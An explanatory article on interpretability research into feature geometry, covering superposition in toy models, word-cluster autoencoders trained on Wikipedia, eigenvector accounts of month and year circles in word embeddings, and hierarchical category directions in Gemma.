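Superposition alone doesn't explain why related features lie close together. If a model simply has more features than dimensions, overlap is an error to keep small, and it shouldn't matter which features overlap. In the Apollo Research post *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, Mendel (2024) argued that a UMAP plot of the features would then be a random mess. Real plots, however, have structure that people can explore for hours.

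Researchers expected features to spread apart because they did so in small artificial networks with mostly unrelated inputs. When researchers later trained the same kind of network on words from Wikipedia, related words had similar directions, and this overlap often made the network more accurate.

### Unrelated features spread apart

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks to compress a list of feature strengths into fewer dimensions and then rebuild the list. Each feature was usually zero and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1. The network computes

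$$\hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W f + b),$$

where $f$ is the list of strengths and $W$ contains one direction $w_i$ for each feature. Multiplying by $W$ adds up the directions of the active features, and multiplying by $W^\top$ measures the result along those same directions. The offset $b$, or bias, and the ReLU do the same job as in a sparse autoencoder's encoder.

With five features and two dimensions, the layout depended on how often the features were active. When they were nearly always active, the network represented the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

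Opposite directions work well for features that are rarely active together. Suppose two features share one dimension, with directions 1 and −1. The ReLU removes the negative interference, as it does with three directions in a plane, so the network fails only when both features are active and cancel. If each feature is independently active 5% of the time, a formula from Shi and colleagues gives an expected squared error of 0.005, compared with 0.05 for storing one feature and dropping the other.

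With more features and dimensions, training amounts to packing points on a sphere while keeping them far apart. Elhage and colleagues found that the features formed triangles, tetrahedra and other regular shapes, though they suspected that some of this regularity was specific to their toy model.

They also tested features that were always active together and features that were never active together.

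| Features | Dimensions | Resulting layout |
|---|---|---|
| Two pairs, partners always active together | 2 | Partners at right angles |
| Three pairs, partners always active together | 2 | A hexagon with partners side by side |
| Two sets of ten, each set always active together | 10 | Nearly right angles within each set |
| Two pairs, partners never active together | 2 | Partners in opposite directions |

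Features that are always active together would cancel each other if they pointed in opposite directions. Placing them at right angles avoids interference between them. If the space has too few dimensions for that, giving them similar directions at least makes each one strengthen the other's reading. When the three pairs in the second row were active more often, the partners in each pair merged into a single direction, which preserved their sum but lost the difference between them.

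This work found related features close together only when the model lacked room to place them at right angles. That is hard to reconcile with Gemma 2 2B, where features that fire together tend to have similar directions even though the model has ample room to keep them apart.

Correlations between features also make their layout more repeatable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared the cosines between features in ten toy models that started from different random values. With six independent features in two dimensions, the cosines in one model had an average correlation of 0.18 with those in another, so chance largely determined which features overlapped. When the features were correlated as a whole group, the average rose to 0.92. It was still 0.80 with 90 features in 30 dimensions.

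### Ten thousand words and a few hundred dimensions

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) used the network from the toy models but gave it data from real text. They chose the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words. For every run of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, they recorded which of these words occurred, ignoring order and repetition. This produced about 1.6 million lists for training and 180,000 for testing.

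Each list is a row of 10,000 ones and zeros. The autoencoder has to compress it into a few hundred dimensions and then recover which words were in the list. Every feature is a word that the researchers chose in advance, so they can inspect its direction without estimating it. This avoids one concern that arises with Gemma, where training a sparse autoencoder can itself make features that fire together overlap.

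The network's reading for word $i$ is

$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\underbrace{\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i}\langle w_i, w_j\rangle f_j}_{\text{interference}} + b_i\Big).$$

The signal is the word's own contribution, $f_i\lVert w_i\rVert^2$, where $f_i$ is 1 if the word is in the list and 0 if it isn't, and $\lVert w_i\rVert^2$ is the squared length of its vector. Each other word in the list adds interference of $\langle w_i, w_j\rangle$, the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so words with similar directions raise each other's readings. The bias $b_i$ is the same for every list, and a negative bias prevents weak interference from producing a positive reading. The correct reading is 1 for a word in the list and 0 for any other.

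Suppose the vectors for "Christmas", "December" and "carol" each have a squared length of 0.5, and each pair overlaps by 0.3 (a cosine of 0.6). If the bias for "Christmas" is −0.2, its readings are as follows.

| Words in the list | Calculation | Reading for "Christmas" | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Christmas" alone | 0.5 − 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |
| All three | 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 |
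| "December" alone | 0.3 − 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| "December" and "carol" | 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

Overlap raises the reading from 0.3 to 0.9 when "Christmas" appears with the words that usually accompany it, and produces a false reading when those words appear without it. A bias of −0.6 would remove both false readings, but it would also lower the reading for all three words to 0.5 and the reading for "Christmas" alone to zero.

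The overlap is worthwhile only if the words occur together often enough. In a set of 100 lists that all contain both "December" and "carol", the overlaps give a squared error for "Christmas" of 0.01 in each list that contains it and 0.16 in each list that doesn't. Without overlaps or a bias, the reading would be 0.5 when "Christmas" is present and 0 when it is absent, giving squared errors of 0.25 and 0. The overlaps therefore give a lower total error if "Christmas" is in more than 40 of the 100 lists.

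The trained network worked similarly. On its own, "Christmas" had a reading of only 0.2. In 81% of the test lists that contained it, interference from words such as "December" and "day" brought the reading closer to 1. The contributions from the twelve months nearly cancelled out when all were present, so a list naming every month didn't produce a false "Christmas".

The effect was stronger for "Beatles" and the band members' surnames, which were too rare to get nearly independent directions. The network could hardly recover any of these words in isolation, but on real lists it predicted each of them with an $R^2$ above 0.5, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Context again improved the reading for "Beatles" in 81% of the test lists that contained the word. For "mbar", a unit of air pressure, context helped in every list that contained it, because of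 words such as "barometric".

The network infers these readings partly from context. If a list mentions the Beatles but comes from an article on an unrelated subject, the context provides less information, and the network may fail to detect the word.

### Why limited space favours overlap

In the simplest case, two words always occur together and have to share one dimension. If both have the direction $1/\sqrt{2}$, each contributes ½ to its own reading and ½ to the other's, so both readings are 1. The squared lengths add up to 1, whereas storing the words separately at full strength would take two dimensions and a total squared length of 2.

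The same saving is available on a larger scale. Without the ReLU, the best possible autoencoder performs principal component analysis. It projects each list onto the $m$ directions along which the lists vary most, where $m$ is the number of dimensions available. The matrix $W^\top W$ is then a projection, and the squared lengths of all the word vectors add up to

$$\lVert W\rVert_F^2 = \sum_i \lVert w_i\rVert^2 = \operatorname{tr}(W^\top W) = m.$$

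If the network instead relied on each word's own signal and treated interference as noise, every vector would need a squared length of about 1, so the squared lengths would sum to about $d$, the number of words. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the sum would be roughly 10,000 rather than 200.

Weight decay, a penalty on the size of a network's weights, favours the solution with the smaller total. It is also common in training language models. A tight bottleneck also favours this solution, because thousands of full-length vectors would interfere heavily in 200 dimensions, while shared directions can capture much of what the lists have in common.

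If the lists, with each word's average subtracted, varied along only $m$ directions, the projection would rebuild them perfectly. The signal provides a fraction $\lVert w_i\rVert^2$ of the correct reading, so interference would provide the rest. A word whose vector had a squared length of 0.02, the average in the example with 200 dimensions, would get 98% of its reading from other words.

Real text doesn't fit exactly into so few directions, and the part that doesn't fit produces false readings. The trained network arranges words so that interference is often helpful, and its ReLU and negative biases suppress many of the false readings.

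This also helps explain why Elhage and colleagues saw right angles and merged pairs instead of broad clusters. Each of their correlated pairs varied independently of the others, so no small set of directions described most of the data. A Wikipedia article about football, by contrast, makes hundreds of words more likely at once. Shi and colleagues conclude from the two studies that whether features separate or align depends on the training objective and the overall pattern of the data, as well as on correlation.

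Prieto and colleagues used artificial data with twelve features correlated in a ring, like the months, and saw the network change from one solution to the other as they gave it more dimensions. With fewer than six dimensions, the features' directions formed a circle in the right order. With six to ten, the ReLU network used pairs of opposite directions instead. With twelve, each feature could have its own dimension, and there was no circle, although the correlations in the data were the same.

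### Clusters that fade and return

On the Wikipedia lists, a network with 200 dimensions produced clear clusters, including ones for verbs, proper names and sports. A cluster of scientific words contained smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. With 800 dimensions, the same lists produced weaker clusters. Adding weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, made the clusters clear again.

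The evidence for these changes is visual. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, sort the 4,000 most frequent words into categories, corrected the categories by hand, and coloured the words by category on UMAP maps. Clusters also appeared with t-SNE and a third mapping method, so they don't depend on UMAP. However, maps like these don't reliably reflect the cosines. Average cosines within and between the categories would have measured the fading directly.

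The researchers measured overlap more directly for months and Roman numerals by adding up the overlaps within each group as the network grew. Both groups formed ordered patterns in small networks. As the number of dimensions increased, the features for months were the first to approach right angles to one another, while those for the rarer Roman numerals kept their order for longer. The number of dimensions at which a cluster dissolves therefore depends partly on how common its words are.

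Even words that the network represented poorly, with an $R^2$ below 0.3, formed meaningful clusters on the map. The network had placed them along directions they shared with related words but hadn't stored enough to tell whether each one was present. If language models do the same, a feature's neighbourhood could show what a concept is related to even when the model stores few details about the concept itself.

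Prieto and colleagues tested how much the network relied on the ReLU by trying to recover the words from the compressed lists with a purely linear decoder. In a network with 800 dimensions, and with an $R^2$ threshold of 0.5, the linear decoder recovered the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder, and the remaining 5,405 presumably fell short of the threshold with either decoder. Helpful interference therefore hadn't replaced filtering for most words, though a word such as "Beatles" can benefit from both.

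The length of text used to make each word list also affects the results. Longer stretches contain more words but need fewer principal components to explain 95% of the variation, and a linear decoder can then reproduce more of the network's output. Twenty lines or paragraphs is a long stretch, which favours words that share a topic over words that share a grammatical role. The blocks of 256 tokens in the Gemma study had a similar bias. Prieto and colleagues also found clusters using stretches half as long in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, so the result isn't limited to Wikipedia or to one length of text.

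### When the task requires the layout

Some orderly layouts do not come from correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained two small networks on tasks in which every pair of inputs occurred together equally often. One network learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed value, as the hours on a clock do at twelve. If they wrap around at 113, for example, 100 + 20 is 7. The other network received two of the 1,000 largest US cities and had to give the direction from one to the other, such as north-west.

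Both networks developed orderly layouts anyway. The numbers formed circles, because adding angles on a circle wraps around. The cities formed a map of the United States, because subtracting one city's coordinates from another's gives the direction between them. A linear probe fitted on some cities predicted the coordinates of others with an $R^2$ of 0.98.

The researchers then removed parts of the representation to see which parts the networks needed. In one test, they kept only the directions that carried the coordinates or the positions on the circles, discarding over 90% of the dimensions. In the other, they removed only those directions.

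| Task | Accuracy before removal | Only these directions kept | Only these directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions between cities | 97.9% | 93.2% | 22.4% |
| Modular addition | 100% | 94.0% | 3.1% |

Prieto and colleagues distinguish these layouts from the word clusters by what the features represent. A presence-coding feature represents whether something is there, such as the word "cat". In their account, these features form clusters or circles only if they are correlated and the network is short of space. A value-coding feature represents a quantity, such as latitude, along a direction. The layout follows from the values themselves, so it would remain even if the network had plenty of room.

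Scaling also affects the two kinds of feature differently. Strengthening a presence-coding feature for the Golden Gate Bridge intensifies the same concept, at least until the output starts to describe the model itself as the bridge. Doubling a latitude of 30 degrees gives 60 degrees, a different location.

The calendar circles in language models could come from correlations in text or from their usefulness for computation. GPT-2's circles may come purely from which days and months occur together in text, since it can do hardly any calendar arithmetic. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles for this arithmetic, but the circles could still have arisen from correlations first and become useful later.

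Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a layout matches how often its features are active together. This test works well for the artificial tasks, where the researchers had removed the correlations, but it is much less decisive for ordinary text. Writers tend to mention neighbouring cities together, so a map could come from those mentions, from a need to calculate with locations, or from both.

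### From word lists to language models

The autoencoder uses the same vector to store a word and to read it back, so two similar stored directions necessarily affect each other's readings. A language model can use separate directions for storing and reading, so its features could be close without helping or disturbing each other. In that case, the calculation for "Christmas" would not apply. Prieto and colleagues list autoencoders with separate storing and reading vectors as a subject for future work.

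They repeated the experiment with a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and again found clusters of related words and a circle of months. However, they had trained it to report which words had appeared so far in the text, which is still compressing a word list, and it used the same vectors for input and output. Predicting the next word has different requirements, and the experiment doesn't test the explanation Bricken and colleagues favoured, that neighbouring features have similar effects on the output.

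The features also differ, in that a vocabulary word is either in a list or not, while a feature such as inner conflict has to be worked out from the text and can be present to varying degrees. Prieto and colleagues infer that the mechanism operates in language models because the clusters look like those that Templeton and colleagues and others found, and because language models also have limited space and are trained with weight decay. They didn't change a language model's width or weight decay to see whether its clusters faded and returned, or use correlations in text to predict which of its features would be neighbours.

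## Months, years and places: predicting the layout from word counts

Suppose writers mention two months together more often the closer they are in time, so January appears near February more often than near July. A model that learned only from these counts would place the twelve months around a circle, and researchers can calculate that circle before looking at the model. The calculation is exact only for static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context, but similar shapes also appear in language models.

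### The company a word keeps

The distributional hypothesis is the idea that a word's surroundings reveal its meaning. Papers usually credit it to two linguists of the 1950s, J. R. Firth in Britain and Zellig Harris in the United States. Firth wrote the famous version, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, reread both linguists and found that their theories were quite different.

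Firth was interested in words that habitually appear together, and he counted the people and objects in the situation as part of the context. Harris wanted to describe language without referring to anything outside it, and he compared the surroundings of different words. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost the same surroundings, whereas "oculist" and "lawyer" share only some of theirs.

Two words can appear in the same contexts but rarely together. A writer who uses "oculist" has little reason to add "eye-doctor" to the same sentence. But both words will appear near "glasses" and "appointment", so comparing their contexts will show that they are similar.

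### From counts to vectors

The word-embedding method word2vec applies this idea by giving each word a vector and training the vectors so that two words have a high dot product if they often appear near each other and a low one if they rarely do. With enough dimensions, the best dot product for words $i$ and $j$ would equal their pointwise mutual information (PMI), $\log(P_{ij}/P_iP_j)$, where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding the two words near each other and $P_iP_j$ is what that probability would be if the words occurred independently.

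In practice, the vectors have far fewer dimensions than there are words, so they can't reproduce the whole table of word pairs. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out which part of the table they keep. They replaced word2vec's loss with an approximation that they could solve exactly, for a particular weighting of the word pairs. The vectors then try to reproduce this table:

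$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}.$$

The numerator is the pair's actual probability minus its chance probability, and the denominator is the average of the two. The result is close to PMI unless the two probabilities are far apart.

| How often the pair appears together | $M^\star$ | PMI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −2 | −∞ |
| Half as often as by chance | −0.67 | −0.69 |
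| As often as by chance | 0 | 0 |
| Twice as often | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Three times as often | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Ten times as often | 1.64 | 2.30 |

The limits of −2 and 2 are useful because PMI becomes extremely negative for pairs of words that almost never occur together. A method fitted directly to PMI would use much of its limited space on those pairs.

We need the eigenvectors of this table to see what the vectors keep. An eigenvector gives each word a score. If we replace each word's score with a weighted sum of all the words' scores, with the table's entries for that word as weights, the result is the original scores all multiplied by one number, the eigenvalue. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues account for most of what is in the table.

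Karkada and colleagues proved that vectors with $d$ dimensions keep the $d$ leading eigenvectors:

$$W_{i\mu} = \Phi_{i\mu}\sqrt{\lambda_\mu}.$$

The $\mu$-th coordinate of word $i$'s vector is the word's score $\Phi_{i\mu}$ in eigenvector $\mu$, multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue $\lambda_\mu$. The whole set of vectors may also be rotated, which doesn't change the distances between them. On Wikipedia text, these vectors closely matched those from word2vec in their main directions and in their results on standard tests. The main directions corresponded to recognisable topics.

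### Four seasons on a circle

Finding the eigenvectors usually takes a computer, but for some concepts the counts are regular enough to find them by hand. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) assumes that how often two months appear together, relative to chance, depends only on the interval between them. January and March then have the same entry in the table as June and August. The paper calls this translation symmetry, because shifting every month by the same amount leaves the table unchanged.

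The four seasons make a smaller example. With invented numbers, the table might look like this:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Summer | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Autumn | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

One possible set of scores, in the order of the table, is (1, 0, −1, 0). Winter's new score is 1×1 + 0.4×0 + 0×(−1) + 0.4×0 = 1. Spring's is 0.4×1 + 1×0 + 0.4×(−1) + 0×0 = 0. Summer's is −1 and autumn's is 0, so the pattern is unchanged and its eigenvalue is 1. The table has four such patterns.

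| Pattern | Eigenvalue | Coordinates of the four seasons |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.8 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 | 0.71, 0, −0.71, 0 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1 | 0, 0.71, 0, −0.71 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.2 | 0.22, −0.22, 0.22, −0.22 |

Each pattern, scaled to length 1 and multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, gives one coordinate for each season. The pattern with eigenvalue 1.8 gives every season the same coordinate, so it doesn't separate them. The two patterns with eigenvalue 1 put winter at (0.71, 0), spring at (0, 0.71), summer at (−0.71, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.71), in calendar order around a circle. The remaining pattern raises winter and summer slightly and lowers the other two, bending the circle into a saddle. Karkada and colleagues found the same saddle when they plotted the months in three dimensions, and called it a "Calendar Pringle".

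Other numbers would give a circle too. Any table with this symmetry has waves as its eigenvectors, and each wave comes as a sine and a cosine with equal eigenvalues. (The fastest wave can be an exception, as with the seasons.) If counts fall smoothly as the interval grows, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues. For a month at angle $\theta$ in the year, the coordinates are proportional to

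$$(a_1\cos\theta,\; a_1\sin\theta,\; a_2\cos 2\theta,\; a_2\sin 2\theta,\; \dots).$$

The first pair of components traces a circle, and later pairs add smaller ripples. In the Wikipedia counts, the values for pairs of months fall almost exponentially as the months get further apart, with an adjustment because the year wraps around. When the fall is gradual, $a_2$ is about half of $a_1$ and $a_3$ about a third. A plot of the first two components therefore shows a clean circle, even though the full shape is more complicated.

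### Years and places

Historical years don't wrap around, so their curve has two open ends. The eigenvectors are still waves, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles over the period. The leading eigenvector runs from one extreme in the early years to the other in the late years, turning back slightly near the ends. The second is high in the middle of the period and low at both ends. Plotting these two against each other gives an arch, and the faster waves add ripples to it in further dimensions.

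These waves explain why a linear probe, a weighted sum of the coordinates, can recover a date. A sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and each additional wave improves the approximation. In the cyclic case, one frequency accounts for 61% of the variance of a straight line, five account for 89% and ten for 94%. In an open sequence, half a wave, rising from −1 to 1, accounts for almost 99%.

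Karkada and colleagues tested this on word vectors for the years 1900 to 2020, training probes on 60 years chosen at random and testing them on another 60. As they used more components, the training error fell at about the rate they had predicted. With 60 components, a probe could fit its 60 training years perfectly, but its error on the test years rose sharply. Penalizing large weights prevented this rise.

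Places vary in two directions instead of one. If places appear together less often the farther apart they are, the leading eigenvectors are slow waves across the map, and a probe can combine them to read latitude and longitude. Real places are unevenly spaced, so there is no simple formula for their predicted positions. For the 48 contiguous US states, the researchers assumed that $M^\star$ falls exponentially with distance and computed the eigenvectors numerically.

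### How close the match is

The word vectors covered the 25,000 most frequent words and came from the English Wikipedia of November 2023, about 2.7 billion words after cleaning. Two words counted as appearing together if they were at most 16 words apart, with closer pairs counting for more. This window is much shorter than the 20 lines or paragraphs that Prieto and colleagues used for their word lists, yet months formed a circle in both studies.

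For months and years, Karkada and colleagues compared the predictions with these vectors and with activations in Gemma 2 2B, which they prompted with phrases such as "The month of the year is January". For the states, they also used EmbeddingGemma, a Google model that converts whole texts into vectors. They made the comparisons using plots of the principal components and tables of the dot products between all pairs of vectors. The shapes look very similar, but the paper gives no single score for the fit, so it's hard to say how much of each model's layout the theory explains.

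For months and years, the theory has one free parameter, the rate at which co-occurrence falls as the interval grows. The researchers estimated it from the word counts, so they couldn't tune it to fit the vectors. For the states, they chose the parameters by visual inspection, but they report that the result hardly depends on them. The theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves correctly but usually not their absolute size. One reason is that it assumes a table without negative eigenvalues, while the real table has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

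The match with the Wikipedia vectors is less surprising because the researchers calculated those vectors directly from $M^\star$ instead of running word2vec. The comparison therefore tests only whether the counts have the assumed symmetry. They mostly do, but the curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers at great length.

Gemma 2 2B is the harder test of the theory because its activations don't come from a table of word counts. They also have structure that the theory doesn't predict. The model splits numbers into single digits, so years that end in the same digits, such as 1735 and 1835, have similar activations. For the states, the researchers left out the strongest component because it mainly separated two-token names, such as West Virginia, from the rest.

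"May" is also a verb, which displaces its static vector from the circle of months, and the researchers excluded it when they calculated the axes of their plot. In Gemma, May stayed displaced through all the layers when the prompt was just the name of the month. When the prompt made clear that the word was a month, May gradually moved towards its place on the circle through the layers.

The theory is therefore proved for word embeddings but only observed to fit language models. Other research gives a reason to expect this fit, since it found that language models learn which pairs of tokens go together before more complex patterns. But the comparison with Gemma is a correlation. A stronger test would be to train two small language models on texts that differ in how often the months appear together, and check whether the circle changes as predicted.

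### Distances along the curve

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, explain the same shapes without using word counts. They describe a concept as a set of values with distances between them, such as years on a line or colours on a wheel. They assume that similar values have similar vectors, and specifically that the cosine between two nearby vectors depends smoothly on the squared distance between their values. From this they prove that distance along the curve of vectors is proportional to the distance between the values.

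They also suggest why a curve might bend through more dimensions than seem necessary. A linear readout from a nearly straight curve can recover the year but little else. If the curve bends, other readouts can compute more complicated functions of the year. This would make the ripples useful to the model. Karkada and colleagues explain the ripples as a result of the word counts, whether or not they are useful, and both explanations could be true.

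In vectors for calendar dates from an OpenAI text-embedding model, distance along the curve had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between two dates. The result for colours was weaker. For years of the twentieth century, Modell and colleagues used activations from GPT-2 Small, after isolating the part that Engels and colleagues had linked to years with a sparse autoencoder. The years lay in almost perfect order along the curve, but recent years were further apart.

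The distances fitted much better, with a correlation of 0.99, when the researchers measured each year by the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when GPT-2 was released. On that scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 takes up 4.6 times as much of the curve as the decade from 1900 to 1910. They tried this scale after the ordinary one had failed, so it needs checking on another model. If it holds up, translation symmetry is only approximate for years in GPT-2, because under exact symmetry every decade would take up the same amount of the curve.

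The two accounts also differ for very short intervals. If co-occurrence falls exponentially, the squared distance between two vectors is roughly proportional to the interval, so quadrupling a short interval only doubles the distance. Modell and colleagues assume the distance also quadruples. Keeping only the slow waves would reconcile the two accounts, since a sum of a few slow waves is a smooth curve. Modell and colleagues did have to reduce the text embeddings to a few principal components before the distances matched, although they attribute this to other kinds of similarity in the remaining components.

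### Deleting every pair of months

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the months form a circle because writers mention neighbouring months together. They set the count for every pair of months to what chance would give, which makes all 144 month-month entries in $M^\star$ zero. They left the rest of the 25,000-word table unchanged and calculated vectors with 1,000 dimensions.

The months still formed a circle in the right order. The dot products between their vectors also came close to the original values of the deleted month-month entries.

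The information came from other words. "Ski" appears more with December than with August, and "beach" appears more with August. In the four-season example, we can set all the entries between seasons to zero and add four helper words, "ski", "blossom", "beach" and "harvest". Winter's entries with the helpers are 1, 0.4, 0 and 0.4, and spring's are 0.4, 1, 0.4 and 0. Winter's entries have a cosine of 0.61 with spring's but only 0.24 with summer's. If the helpers have the same entries with each other as the seasons originally did, the three leading eigenvectors of the eight-word table put the seasons back on a circle, with a radius of 0.47 instead of 0.71.

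In the theory, the compression is essential because vectors with as many dimensions as there are words would reproduce the zeros. Vectors with fewer dimensions have to favour patterns that run through many words, such as the yearly cycle.

Karkada and colleagues describe the time of year as a hidden variable. Each seasonal word is most common at one date and becomes rarer away from it. If words otherwise occur independently, the count for any two of them depends only on the interval between their dates, so the symmetry does not have to be assumed. The eigenvalue of the yearly wave also grows with the number of seasonal words. If there are 1,000 of them, and their entries in the table swing between 0.2 and −0.2 over the year, the eigenvalue is 100. Deleting 144 entries, none larger than 2, changes it by at most 24.

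In a smaller experiment, ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, while the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not. The researchers had picked the seasonal words by how their similarity to each month rose and fell over the year, so the selection already used the order of the months. This weakens only the small experiment, since the large one used the whole vocabulary. Adding randomly chosen words also reduced the error, though more slowly.

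### Kings, queens and missing pairs

The removal experiment has a precedent in word analogies. The words "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" still form a parallelogram after researchers delete the sentences that contain the matching pairs, such as "king" with "queen".

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain this by describing each word with yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female. They assume that each attribute independently affects which words appear nearby. For example, being royal makes "palace" more likely by the same factor for men and women. Because these factors multiply, their logarithms add, so the PMI of two words is a sum with one term for each attribute. The leading eigenvectors then correspond to single attributes.

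If royal and female are the only attributes and are equally important, "king" is at (1, −1), "man" at (−1, −1) and "woman" at (−1, 1). "King" minus "man" plus "woman" is (1, 1), the position of "queen". With eight attributes there are 256 possible words, so the table has 65,536 entries. Deleting every pair that differs only in gender removes 256 entries, or 0.4%, and hardly affects the leading eigenvectors. Korchinski and colleagues made similar deletions in Wikipedia counts and found that accuracy on a standard set of analogies fell very little.

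Yes-or-no attributes produce parallelograms, while continuous ones such as the time of year produce circles and curves. Karkada and colleagues combined both in one model and showed that the two kinds of structure occupy separate directions, so a word can have a place in the calendar and also take part in analogies.

### Landmarks that nobody mentions together

The removal result suggests that two landmarks could lie close together even if no text names both. A small San Francisco museum might never appear in the same passage as Alcatraz, but writers would mention each near "San Francisco", "bay" and "ferry". This is an inference, because Karkada and colleagues deleted counts only for months, though they say a similar argument applies to geography. Someone could test it by setting the counts between all San Francisco landmarks to chance, recalculating the vectors and checking whether the landmarks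 are still neighbours.

Even a positive result would apply only to word vectors. Features found by an autoencoder, such as those near the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, also depend on the autoencoder's size and sparsity penalty, and no one has derived the angles between such features from word counts.

Prieto and colleagues suggested comparing a layout with how often its features are active together, but a low rate wouldn't rule out word counts as the cause of a cluster. In the altered table, the months have no tendency to appear together, and their circle still comes entirely from word counts. Word counts could also fully explain why the features for logical inconsistencies and relationship breakups are near Sonnet's inner-conflict feature, even if they are rarely active in the same passage. To rule out word counts, a study would have to compare the layout with vectors calculated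 from the whole vocabulary.

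## Animals and plants: how a hierarchy appears in the layout

Most nouns belong to categories that nest inside each other. A daisy is a flower, a flower is a plant, and a plant is an organism. If a model's layout follows this hierarchy, "daisy" should be close to "poppy", farther from "oak", and farther still from "owl". One explanation for such nesting is based on what it would allow a model to do, and another on how often words appear together.

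### Changing the bird without changing the animal

A language model's last step takes the dot product of the final activation with one vector for each token in its vocabulary, called the token's unembedding vector. The larger the dot product, the more probable the token. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, asked what an "animal" direction must look like if adding it to the activation makes animal words more probable and does nothing else. Such a direction shouldn't favour "dog" over "cat", or mammals over birds, because those are choices among animals.

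This requirement determines much of the geometry. To raise the score of every animal word equally, the direction must have the same dot product with all of them. With a suitable choice of origin, its dot product with every other word is zero. If we write $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ for the animal vector and $\ell_{\text{bird}}$ for the bird vector, it also follows that

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0.$$

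The bird vector is therefore the animal vector plus a refinement at right angles to it. If the two weren't at right angles, adding the animal vector would also change how likely birds are relative to other animals. By the same reasoning, the step from "plant" to "animal" is at right angles to the step from "mammal" to "bird". These right angles hold only after whitening, which rescales the space so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction.

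This produces nested neighbourhoods. "Bird" and "mammal" both contain the animal vector, so they point in similar directions, just as narrow features that share a San Francisco direction would. Park and colleagues note that a sparse autoencoder with separate features for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" would have heavily overlapping directions. They suggest instead representing "animal" and the refinements that turn it into "mammal" or "bird".

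They also predict that categories such as mammal, bird and fish form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four. If the three lay on one line, any step along it that made fish more probable would also change the relative probabilities of mammal and bird.

### Nine hundred categories in Gemma

Park and colleagues tested these predictions on Gemma 2B, a predecessor of Gemma 2 2B. Gemma 2B has 2,048 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. They took categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and kept the 593 noun and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. For each category, they looked for a direction along which its words had a high average position and little spread.

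The direction was fitted to 70% of a category's words. The other 30% had an average position along it close to the predicted value of 1, and random words were close to 0. When the vectors were shuffled among the words, the held-out words were close to 0 too. Llama 3 8B gave similar results.

They then calculated how adding the step from one category to another changes the model's output. The table shows the change in the log odds of a word from the second category against a word from the first, averaged over all such pairs.

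| Step added | Change for that pair of categories | Narrower pair | Change for the narrower pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 | Crystal to food | 0.38 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 | Athlete to player | −0.15 |

On average, the steps hardly affect the narrower choices, but the effect on individual words varies more. For pairs of a mammal and a reptile, the changes have a standard deviation of 1.22, enough to multiply or divide the odds by about 3.4. The researchers fitted the directions to the same words that they used for the table, and the changes follow directly from dot products between vectors. The table therefore tests the geometry of the output vectors, not how the model behaves when it generates text.

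### Are the right angles an artefact?

The cosine between a parent's vector and the step from parent to child was close to zero, as predicted. Random directions in 2,048 dimensions are also nearly at right angles, so Park and colleagues repeated the calculation with a randomly chosen category as the parent, and the cosine was far from zero. But this control is easy to pass, because the step is the child's vector minus the parent's. If the child's vector and the random parent's are equally long and at right angles, the cosine is −0.71. A cosine near zero means that the child's vector contains the full parent vector, which wouldn't happen by chance with unrelated vectors.

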